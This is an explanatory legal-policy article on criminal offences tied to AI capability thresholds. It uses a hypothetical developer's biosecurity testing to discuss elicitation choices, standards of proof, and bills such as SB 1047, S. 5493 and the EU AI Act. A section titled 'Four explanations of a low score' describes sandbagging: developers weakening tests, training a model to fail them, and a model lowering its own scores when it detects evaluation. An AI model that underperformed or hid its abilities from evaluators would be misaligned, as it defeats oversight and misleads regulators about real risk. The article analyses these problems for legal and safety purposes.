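# Criminal Offences Triggered by AI Capability Thresholds: Developer Self-Testing, Sandbagging and Proof

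## Offences that depend on what a model can do

A threshold offence is a crime that depends partly on what an artificial intelligence model can do. Legislators set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a duty, restriction or penalty begins, and a prosecutor must prove, among other things, that the model has reached it. A law might forbid the release of a model that can help an untrained person make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers unaided. Legislators have begun to propose such penalties, for instance in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced in September 2026.

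Capability thresholds began as company policy. From 2023, the leading AI developers published safety frameworks that name these thresholds and set out what the company will do at each. The frameworks later became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Under the frameworks, each developer tests its own model and decides whether it has reached a threshold. If a criminal penalty depends on the result, the company that designs, runs and reports the test is also the company that would stand trial.

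Suppose a developer called Larkfield has just trained a model, L4, and a statute makes it a crime to release a model that can significantly help a person with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon. (The wording is close to a line in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The policy gives an undergraduate science degree as its example of a basic technical background.) Nobody at Larkfield knows whether L4 is such a model. Its engineers trained it by adjusting an enormous number of internal settings until its output improved, which doesn't produce a list of abilities, so they have to find out by experiment.

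### Compute, capability and risk

The statute could have used a different kind of threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from two alternatives. One is a compute threshold, which is set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, used 10<sup>26</sup>. Larkfield can find its model's total in its own computer logs, and could have predicted it before training began. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a rougher one to the harm it might cause, so Koessler and colleagues would use it as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look.

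A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. Aviation has had such limits for decades. In the United States, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For L4, the equivalent would be a limit on how much its release may raise the chance of a biological attack. Nobody can yet reliably estimate that chance, which depends on how many people want to carry out an attack, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared.

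Capability is closer to the harm than computation is, and easier to measure than risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds and use risk estimates to help set them. Those thresholds were meant to trigger extra safety measures, where a false alarm wastes time and money. A mistaken conviction is more serious, so the measurement behind a criminal offence has to be more reliable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes all thresholds as imperfect proxies, which focus on what people can measure even where they cannot fully measure the underlying risk.

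### How Larkfield tests its model

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how well a model can do something harmful. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 items that a developer should disclose about such a test in chemistry or biology. Many of these items are choices that the developer makes.

Larkfield begins by defining the threat: who the amateur is, what weapon he wants and how much he can spend. In a worked example by McCaslin and colleagues, the attackers are a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large Amazon study that used a different definition. Its biological attacker worked alone with $7,500, and the volunteers who played him had taken at least one relevant college course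 but had not finished a biology degree. A biology graduate would therefore count as an amateur in McCaslin's example but be too expert for Amazon's study. It is also unclear how many amateurs the model must be able to help. OpenAI sets its threshold at assistance that enables "novice" actors to create known threats, and a critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that this could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them.

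Larkfield cannot let volunteers build a weapon, so it has to test them on substitute tasks, and the choice of tasks can determine the result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with access to AI models of mid-2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks, with models of the same generation, and set them tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core of the work, against 6.6% of the group without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps.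 *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions against comparing such estimates directly, because written, computer-based and laboratory studies measure different things. That is sound scientific advice, but it does not help Larkfield's lawyers, because the words "significantly help" could apply to what either the computer-based or the laboratory study measured.

Trial results also become outdated as models improve. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the laboratory notebooks and AI conversations from that trial. At one step, of 60 participants in the AI group who had asked for materials, 27 went on to use the wrong pieces of DNA and four more used the wrong method. Twelve of the remaining 29 succeeded. Bad advice from the models, as well as poor laboratory technique, may have held the novices back, and Rodriguez and colleagues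 report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. Larkfield could therefore learn rather little about L4 from a 2025 trial with reassuring results.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance in a test, by prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Suppose Larkfield sets its threshold at 60% correct on a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. L4 scores 54% when given the questions once, without aids. Larkfield's engineers then add scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it search the literature and check several attempts against one another, and L4 scores 66%. These figures are invented, but *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports a similar problem. It found models close to its biology threshold with little effort at elicitation, and acknowledges that a stronger effort might have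 put them past it. Tests with volunteers can also miss some of a model's ability. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. Larkfield must also decide whether to test L4 with its safeguards switched on. If it publishes only those results, L4 will look safer than it would be in the hands of someone who had got round the safeguards.

Test results also depend on how the answers are marked. McCaslin and colleagues point out that different scoring methods can give radically different scores, so a tester could pick a flattering one, and that an overly rigid answer key can give a capable model too low a score. Results also depend on what the markers assess. In Gupta and colleagues' study, experts judged whether the model's instruction matched that of a teacher with a doctorate, and on this measure it crossed Amazon's threshold in all four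 fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Measured by how much it improved the volunteers' attack plans, the model crossed only the radiological threshold.

To compare a score with the threshold, Larkfield needs a baseline and a rule. Amazon used ordinary internet search as its baseline, and its rule had two conditions. The improvement had to be statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for the number of comparisons. Significance at that level means that a difference so large would turn up less than one time in twenty if the model had no effect. The improvement also had to be at least a tenth of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, a gain of nine points never counts, however certain it is, and a gain of fifteen does not count if the groups are too small to rule out chance. Both conditions had to hold for plans that volunteers wrote from scratch with the model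 and for plans that they revised with it. Amazon rightly fixed this rule in advance, but another careful team could have chosen a different one.

Smaller studies show how much the rule matters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the developer's model, Beam, with another AI model, Kimi K3, in a trial with few participants and one extreme result, and concludes that neither gives novices material help. Comparing two models mainly shows which of them helps more, and a trial this small is weak evidence that neither helps. The developer does treat the trial as only one part of its assessment. In the worked example by McCaslin and colleagues, a score under 60% counts as strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, while a higher score is only some evidence that the model has it and calls for more testing. Such a test can clear L4 but cannot show that L4 is over the threshold,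 which is what a prosecutor would need.

People make the final decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine this. It judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known weapon but had not crossed the next threshold, which concerns novel weapons, and it holds that view "with some uncertainty". An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that most of the case for "not crossed" rested on sessions in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the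 highest cyber threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's own leaders oversees this process.

By this point Larkfield has made a dozen or more choices, and an honest team could have made most of them either way. Depending on those choices, the same model, L4, could score 54% and be a lawful product, or score 66% and give prosecutors their main evidence against the company.

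### Four explanations of a low score

Suppose that Larkfield reports the 54% and releases L4, and others later find that the model can do far better. The innocent explanation is that the team lacked time or skill and did not know what its tests had missed. This is one form of under-elicitation, which means any testing that brings out less than the model can do, whether by design, neglect or lack of skill.

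Deliberately weak testing looks the same in the published report as unintentionally weak testing. If a manager at Larkfield suspects that L4 would pass 60% with better tools and tells the team not to use them, the testing is still under-elicitation, but it is also sandbagging. Sandbagging is strategic underperformance on an evaluation, whether arranged by the developer or produced by the model. Larkfield could go further and train L4 so that it fails questions like those in the test but keeps the underlying knowledge.

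That last manoeuvre closely resembles legitimate safety work. After its radiological result, Amazon trained the model on examples aimed at the problem, improved its content filters and tested again. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Amazon disclosed all of this, and safety frameworks are meant to prompt this kind of retraining. The difference is whether the developer is trying to remove the dangerous ability or only to lower the score. To tell which, an outsider would have to check whether the ability returns when the question is reworded or the model is trained a little further.

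In the remaining case, L4 lowers its own score without Larkfield intending it, which researchers call model-initiated sandbagging. This could happen if L4 can tell that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and if its training has left it with a tendency to avoid results that lead to restrictions. This case is awkward for the law because Larkfield may have tested in good faith and still been wrong about what L4 can do.

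### Four acts that a law could punish

The statute in the example punishes deploying a model above the capability threshold. A stricter statute could punish possessing one. Larkfield might then commit the offence on the day training ends, before anyone has tested the model. A developer that finds before release that its model is above the threshold, retrains it and tests it again would comply with the statute in the example but would already have broken the stricter one. Under either law, the prosecutor has to prove what L4 can do.

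A law could instead punish failing to test. The AI Act already obliges providers of models above its compute threshold to evaluate them, as Koessler and colleagues note. Such a duty is attractive because it depends on compute, which is easy to measure. The prosecution would not have to prove that L4 is dangerous, only that Larkfield had to test it and did not. But a poor test may satisfy the duty unless the law also specifies how hard the developer must try.

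An offence of lying about a test does not depend on what the model can do. If Larkfield measured 66% and reported 54%, the report is false whether or not L4 could help anybody make a weapon. Such an offence covers forged results and, if carefully drafted, a model trained to fail, but not a developer that tested badly and reported the outcome truthfully.

Finally, a law could make it a crime to disobey an agency's order, such as an order not to release L4 that the agency gives Larkfield after looking at the results. Larkfield then knows exactly what it may not do, and any argument about the model's abilities is about the order and takes place before anyone faces a criminal charge. But the agency can act only on what it learns, and much of that will come from Larkfield.

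Possessing or deploying a model above the capability threshold is the only threshold offence in the strict sense, because it is the only one in which the model's ability is an element of the crime.

### State of mind and standard of proof

Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, called the mental element, as well as a wrongful act. The mental element comes in grades. Intent means that the person aimed at the result. For the grades that matter most to companies, Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability and generative AI, gives the usual American definitions. A person who is aware of the facts that make their conduct criminal acts knowingly, even if they have never heard of the law. To act wilfully, they must also know that the conduct is unlawful. A prosecutor can sometimes prove knowledge through wilful blindness, meaning that the defendant deliberately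 avoided learning the facts. Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a serious risk, and negligence is the failure to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

Which of the low scores is criminal depends on which of these grades the offence requires. An offence that requires knowledge would not cover honest but weak testing, though a negligence offence might cover a team that fell well below competent practice. The manager who forbade better tools may have been wilfully blind. Training L4 to fail is strong evidence of knowledge, because a developer has little reason to hide an ability it does not believe the model has. Where L4 lowered its own score, liability depends on what warnings Larkfield's staff had and what they did about them.

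Past cases suggest that prosecutors need to show specific warnings, and that even then juries are reluctant to convict companies. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, arguing that executives had known of the flaw, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver. Just Security contrasts these cases with that of Marjorie Knoller, whom a California jury convicted of murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. She could have learned of the danger from about thirty earlier incidents, and the appeals concerned how much awareness of danger the charge requires. An internal score of 66% would give Larkfield a similarly specific warning.

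The prosecutor must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, so a jury would have to be sure both of what L4 can do and of what Larkfield's people had in mind. In most civil cases, which may end in a fine or an order but never prison, the claimant need only show that its version is more likely than not to be true. Neither standard corresponds to the 5% in Amazon's rule, which concerns how surprising the data would be if the model gave no help, not how likely it is that the model helps.

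If experts who had seen all the evidence put the chance that L4 is over the threshold at 70%, a regulator could win a civil case on that point, but a prosecutor ought to lose. A finding that the company cannot rule out a crossing, like OpenAI's about Astra, would not meet either standard on its own, although it is a good reason for precautions. If Larkfield tested weakly and holds the only records, the fact that they contain little evidence is itself a source of reasonable doubt.

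## Bills and laws that attach penalties to a capability line

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act contains the clearest threshold offence American legislators have yet drafted. Most other bills and laws on advanced AI apply based on facts that are easier to establish than a model's capability, such as the compute used in training or a company's plan to release a model. They punish false reports, neglected duties or disobedience.

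| Bill or law | Trigger | Who measures | Mental element | Penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, early versions | Compute above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with a way out for models that lack a "hazardous capability" | Developer | Knowing falsehood | Prison for perjury; civil penalties | Superseded in August 2024 |
| SB 1047, final version | Compute above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a training cost above $100 million | Developer, with outside audits | Lack of reasonable care | Civil only | Vetoed, September 2024 |
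| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) | Superintelligence or any of six "precursor" traits; for the pause, 10<sup>25</sup> operations | A new department monitors; no official test reported as a condition of the offence | Recklessness is enough | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Introduced in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Compute | Developer and licensed outside bodies | Knowledge for false reports; wilfulness for the crime | Criminal only for breach of an emergency order | Introduced in July 2026, later revised |
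| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Licensed outside bodies | None reported | Refusal of approval; no crime reported | New Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model | Government evaluators | Intent not needed for liability | Blocked release; liability to third parties; no crime reported | Discussion draft |
| SB 53, California | Compute above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, then the developer's own thresholds | Developer | Good-faith exception for false statements | Civil, up to $1 million per violation | In force |
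| RAISE Act, New York | Close to California's | Developer | Close to California's | Civil, up to $1 million, then $3 million | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Developer; the European Commission may test | Intent or negligence | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
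| US export control law | An item on a control list, or an official notice | Commerce Department | Wilfulness | Up to 20 years in prison | In force |

### SB 1047 and the sworn certificate

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains that the bill was intended to burden only models that could cause massive harm without adequate safeguards, but that it is hard to write a rule that picks out exactly those models. The bill therefore covered models trained on more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and exempted developers who could show that their model was incapable of such harm.

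Under the bill, a safe model was one without a "hazardous capability", meaning the ability to enable certain harms that would be significantly harder to cause without the model. These harms included weapons of mass casualty, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, the same amount of damage by a model acting on its own through conduct that would be criminal in a person, and any other threat of comparable severity. An ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had trained the model further to bring it out, so Larkfield could not have relied on L4's unaided score of 54%.

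The first version of the bill called its exemption a "positive safety determination", which a later version renamed a "limited duty exemption". A developer could claim it before training if the model would perform worse on the relevant benchmarks than one already known to be safe. Otherwise, the developer had to train the model under the full set of precautions, including the means to shut it down promptly, and then test it. To qualify, the developer had to conclude that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, allowing for what the California Legislature's digest calls "a reasonable margin for safety and the possibility of posttraining modifications".

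A developer that claimed the exemption had to submit a certificate, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division, stating the basis for its conclusion. A developer without the exemption had to certify every year that it was complying with its duties, and its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign. The later version of the bill put this yearly certificate under penalty of perjury too. Developers did the measuring themselves, and the division worked largely with documents. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the division would review the yearly reports, advise the attorney general on possible violations and issue guidance on models with hazardous capabilities.

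Even in this form, SB 1047 contained no threshold offence, because the crime was perjury rather than training or releasing a hazardous model. Perjury in California requires a wilful statement that the speaker knows to be untrue, and carries up to four years in prison. A Larkfield officer who had seen L4 score 66% with scaffolding, and then swore that it was nowhere near the line, would have risked prosecution. An officer who knew only of the 54% score, and explained how the team had obtained it, would not have, however capable L4 later proved to be.

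The case is harder when an officer swears without qualification that L4 has no hazardous capability but has little testing to support the claim. California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement that the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to one the speaker knows to be false. The bill reduced this danger by requiring the basis for the conclusion as well as the conclusion itself. It also excused a good-faith error about the exemption if the developer reported it promptly and stopped operating the model until it complied.

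Opponents objected mainly to the threat of prison. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how other people would misuse their software. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (Brookings, 2024) lists the meaning of perjury among the provisions that opponents had misrepresented, along with how confident a developer had to be that its model was safe. Wiener was right about the wording, since an honest mistake is not perjury. But he did not resolve a related worry. An officer who signed the certificate had to swear that a model lacked an ability, which is much harder to show with tests than that it has one.

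In the summer of 2024 an Assembly committee proposed to drop the exemption from SB 1047, a change that the California Assembly's analysis lists beside compulsory outside audits from 2028. Once the exemption was gone, developers had no reason to swear that a model lacked a hazardous capability. Some supporters of regulation regretted the loss. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi says the exemption handled false positives well, because a developer whose model was behind others already known to be safe had only to point that out. He blames its removal on wilful misrepresentation. *Thoughts on SB 1047* similarly concludes that removing it made the bill more costly without improving safety.

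In August Wiener removed perjury from the bill. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* states that the bill "imposes no new criminal liability". The certificates became "statements of compliance", which developers would send to the attorney general. Civil penalties would apply only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

The version of the bill that the legislature passed at the end of August required developers to take reasonable care, and to assess before release whether a model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His main complaint was that the bill selected models by their size and cost, so it could miss smaller, specialised models that were equally dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The veto is therefore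 poor evidence about sworn statements of capability, which had already been removed from the bill. If anything, Newsom's complaint supports looking more closely at what a model can do.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, model legislation from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, also included criminal liability. Zvi's *RTFB* describes how the act combined it with permits, hardware monitoring and civil liability. Criminal liability reached Congress in a much more sweeping form on 23 September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced S. 5493.

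The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it defines a system as superintelligent if it outperforms human cognition in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold in the first part. A system qualified if it matched human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. This matters for a test like Larkfield's, because an ability the model had never shown might count if a little further training would bring it out.

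A second ban, which would have more immediate effect, covers systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The libertarian magazine Reason quotes the bill as defining this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of these traits, and it counts internal company use as deployment.

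This is a threshold offence in the strict sense. The phrases that Reason and Roll Call report come with no score, baseline or margin. Larkfield would have to decide for itself how much help with a weapon amounts to "uplift", and whether a model that tells a lie in a role-playing exercise has the capacity to deceive. (Whether a court would find such wording too vague depends on rulings about other crimes.)

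Reason objects that the bill would outlaw models already in use. When the sponsors announced it, they said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that AI's own contribution to research explained most of the acceleration. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the bill also covers models that "automate" it.

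The sponsors might accept much of this, since they want to stop the most advanced work now. But according to their summary, a new federal agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. The ban on possession therefore needs an exception or a grace period for developers who are complying with the agency.

Despite their severe penalties, the bill's criminal provisions cover reckless as well as intentional violations, according to Reason. The maximum is 20 years in prison "in some cases", Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. For companies, the sponsors' summary lists the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The summary says the penalties also cover attempts, and it likens the prison term to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Federal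 law has a 20-year offence of that type, but it covers people who wilfully take part in a foreign terrorist power's weapons programme or knowingly support it. Under S. 5493, a Larkfield manager who saw a serious risk that L4 had one of the traits and carried on regardless could be guilty without knowing that it had one. The funding ban raises the same question of recklessness for investors, who see far less of the evidence than the engineers do.

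The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts, to monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage. Companies would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call. But none of these accounts describes a test or finding by the department as a condition of the crime. A prosecutor could apparently bring a charge without one, and a developer could not safely wait for one before deciding whether it was breaking the law. Until the department had its own staff and test methods, most of the evidence about a model would come from the company that made it.

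Prosecutors might not need that evidence at first, because the bill would also pause work on systems trained on 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations. Stan reports that the pause would start immediately and last until the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules, and that any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter. The sponsors' summary applies the penalties to the pause as well as the bans. During the pause, a prosecutor who could prove from computer logs that Larkfield had trained L4 on more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have little reason to argue about what L4 can do in biology. The capability offence would matter more for smaller models, and for large ones after the pause.

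Supporters answer doubts about the bill's severity by citing the companies' record. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office points to past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their models outpaced their safeguards, and says none has taken meaningful steps to keep them. Casar told reporters that no other industry operates on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wants "a more measured approach".

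Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Casar has already suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, limited to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Reason points out that this term appears only once in S. 5493, without a definition, so a narrower bill would still need new drafting to set out where the offence begins. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill, written by the campaign group ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private member's bills like this one very rarely become law.

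### Federal bills with a regulator in the middle

The FRONTIER Act, proposed on 23 July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Lori Trahan and others, uses compute as its trigger. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), larger developers would have heavier duties, including publishing risk-management frameworks, undergoing independent audits and reporting incidents. The bill forbids knowingly inaccurate reports, with an exception for good faith, and the only crime it creates is wilfully breaching an emergency order.

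Neither rule requires proof of what L4 can do. If Larkfield released the model in defiance of an emergency order, the prosecutor could prove what its managers knew by producing the order.

The main weakness of the approach is that the good-faith exception protects a company that tests poorly but reports the results truthfully. A regulator that receives an accurate figure of 54% may see no emergency. Lying is riskier than the bill's short list of crimes suggests, because a separate federal statute already makes it a crime, with up to five years in prison, to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency. Unless Congress provided otherwise, a forged evaluation sent to the new regulator could fall under that statute.

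Trahan has since published a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare it with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national standards. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

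The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a licensing system that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Both the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act rely on independent verification organisations, which are licensed outside bodies that assess a developer's safety measures. The idea had appeared before Congress in June 2026, in a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists these organisations among the draft's defined terms.

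The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow. An earlier Senate bill, Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, similarly assigned evaluation to a government programme under the Energy Secretary.

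Hashim and colleagues report no criminal offence in either the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act. They describe the SAFE AI Act as creating liability for unintended actions that a model takes against third parties. Nobody would have to show that the developer intended the harm, so this liability would cover a case that criminal law handles badly, in which a model lowers its own score without its developer's knowledge and then does harm. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three drafts but regret its timetable, under which the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately while most other measures would take 18 months to start.

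Their prospects are uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. Developers are also promoting alternatives. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a leaked draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act, and might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent the release of a dangerous model.

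### State laws and the developer's own thresholds

A year after the veto, California enacted SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and places its main duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law does not set these thresholds, but a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek.

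SB 53 therefore attaches a legal penalty to a capability line the company draws for itself. If Larkfield's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 60% when tested with scaffolding, Larkfield breaks the law by skipping the scaffolding or by ignoring a score of 66%. If the framework promises only "appropriate testing", Larkfield probably breaks no law with its score of 54%. This gives a cautious company some reason to promise less. A company may also change its framework, but it must publish any material change and its justification.

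SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. This exception is narrower than one for honest error, so a Larkfield manager who sincerely believed that L4 was safe after a careless test might not qualify for it. Developers also have to report certain "critical safety incidents", including a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring that behaviour out, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Some model-initiated sandbagging might qualify, but developers can report it only if somebody notices it.

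The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in 2025 forbade a large developer to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and the amendments removed that ban. From January 2027, the act carries civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither New York's statute nor California's imposes prison sentences for what a model can do. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI statute.

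### The EU's rules on how hard to test

The EU's AI Act is the law in force that comes closest to using capability as its formal trigger. Its heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The threshold therefore rises as the leading models improve. A model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to have such capabilities unless its provider (the Act's term for the developer) persuades the European Commission otherwise. Uncertainty about the model therefore counts against the provider, unlike in a criminal trial.

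Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that supplies misleading information or refuses the Commission access to a model for testing. Financial penalties for negligence suit a field where much bad testing may be careless rather than dishonest.

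The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter undertake to use at least state-of-the-art methods to elicit a model's capabilities in their evaluations. These methods must minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, and the code gives sandbagging as an example of such deception. The methods it mentions include scaffolding, tools, prompt engineering, further training and changes to the amount of computation a model may use in answering. Testers must at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario they are assessing. Companies must also give the EU's AI Office random samples of the inputs and outputs from relevant evaluations, so that an outsider can interpret the scores.

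Under the code, Larkfield could not stop testing at 54%, because asking each question once, without aids, is plainly less than a determined amateur with a literature search would do. People could still argue about what counts as state of the art in a given month, and the code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign it, and a provider that has not signed may show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act. But the code describes what competent testing involves, which the American bills and statutes mostly leave open, and a regulator could use that description as a standard when trying to prove negligence.

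### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already makes it a crime in the United States to wilfully export controlled items, including dangerous technologies, without the necessary licence, whether or not any harm follows. Offenders face up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in S. 5493. The Commerce Department decides what needs a licence, either by adding a category to a public list or by notifying a particular company that its product needs one. A notified company knows that the requirement applies to it, much as it would after an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act.

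The department first tried to control AI models by this route with a compute threshold. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights, or internal settings, of unpublished models trained on 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. An older category covers hacking tools, including software specially designed to create, control or deliver programs that break into computers. It fits general-purpose models poorly, because L4 may be able to break into a well-defended network but nobody specially designed it to do so, and the category has no threshold for how well the software must work.

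A notice addressed to one company avoids that difficulty, because the government judges hacking ability before anyone commits a crime, and the jury need only decide whether the company wilfully ignored the notice. But export law governs only transfers abroad and the release of controlled technology to foreign nationals within the United States, so Larkfield could train L4, keep it and sell it to American customers without an export licence.

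## Court rulings on vague definitions and on knowing what a thing can do

No court has yet ruled on a threshold offence. But courts have long ruled on laws that punish people for having or selling a thing with certain properties, such as a rifle that can fire automatically or a powder that resembles an illegal drug. Those rulings are reasonable evidence of how a court would treat a company like Larkfield. Most depend on whether the law described the thing clearly enough, or on what the defendant had to know about it.

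### The American vagueness test

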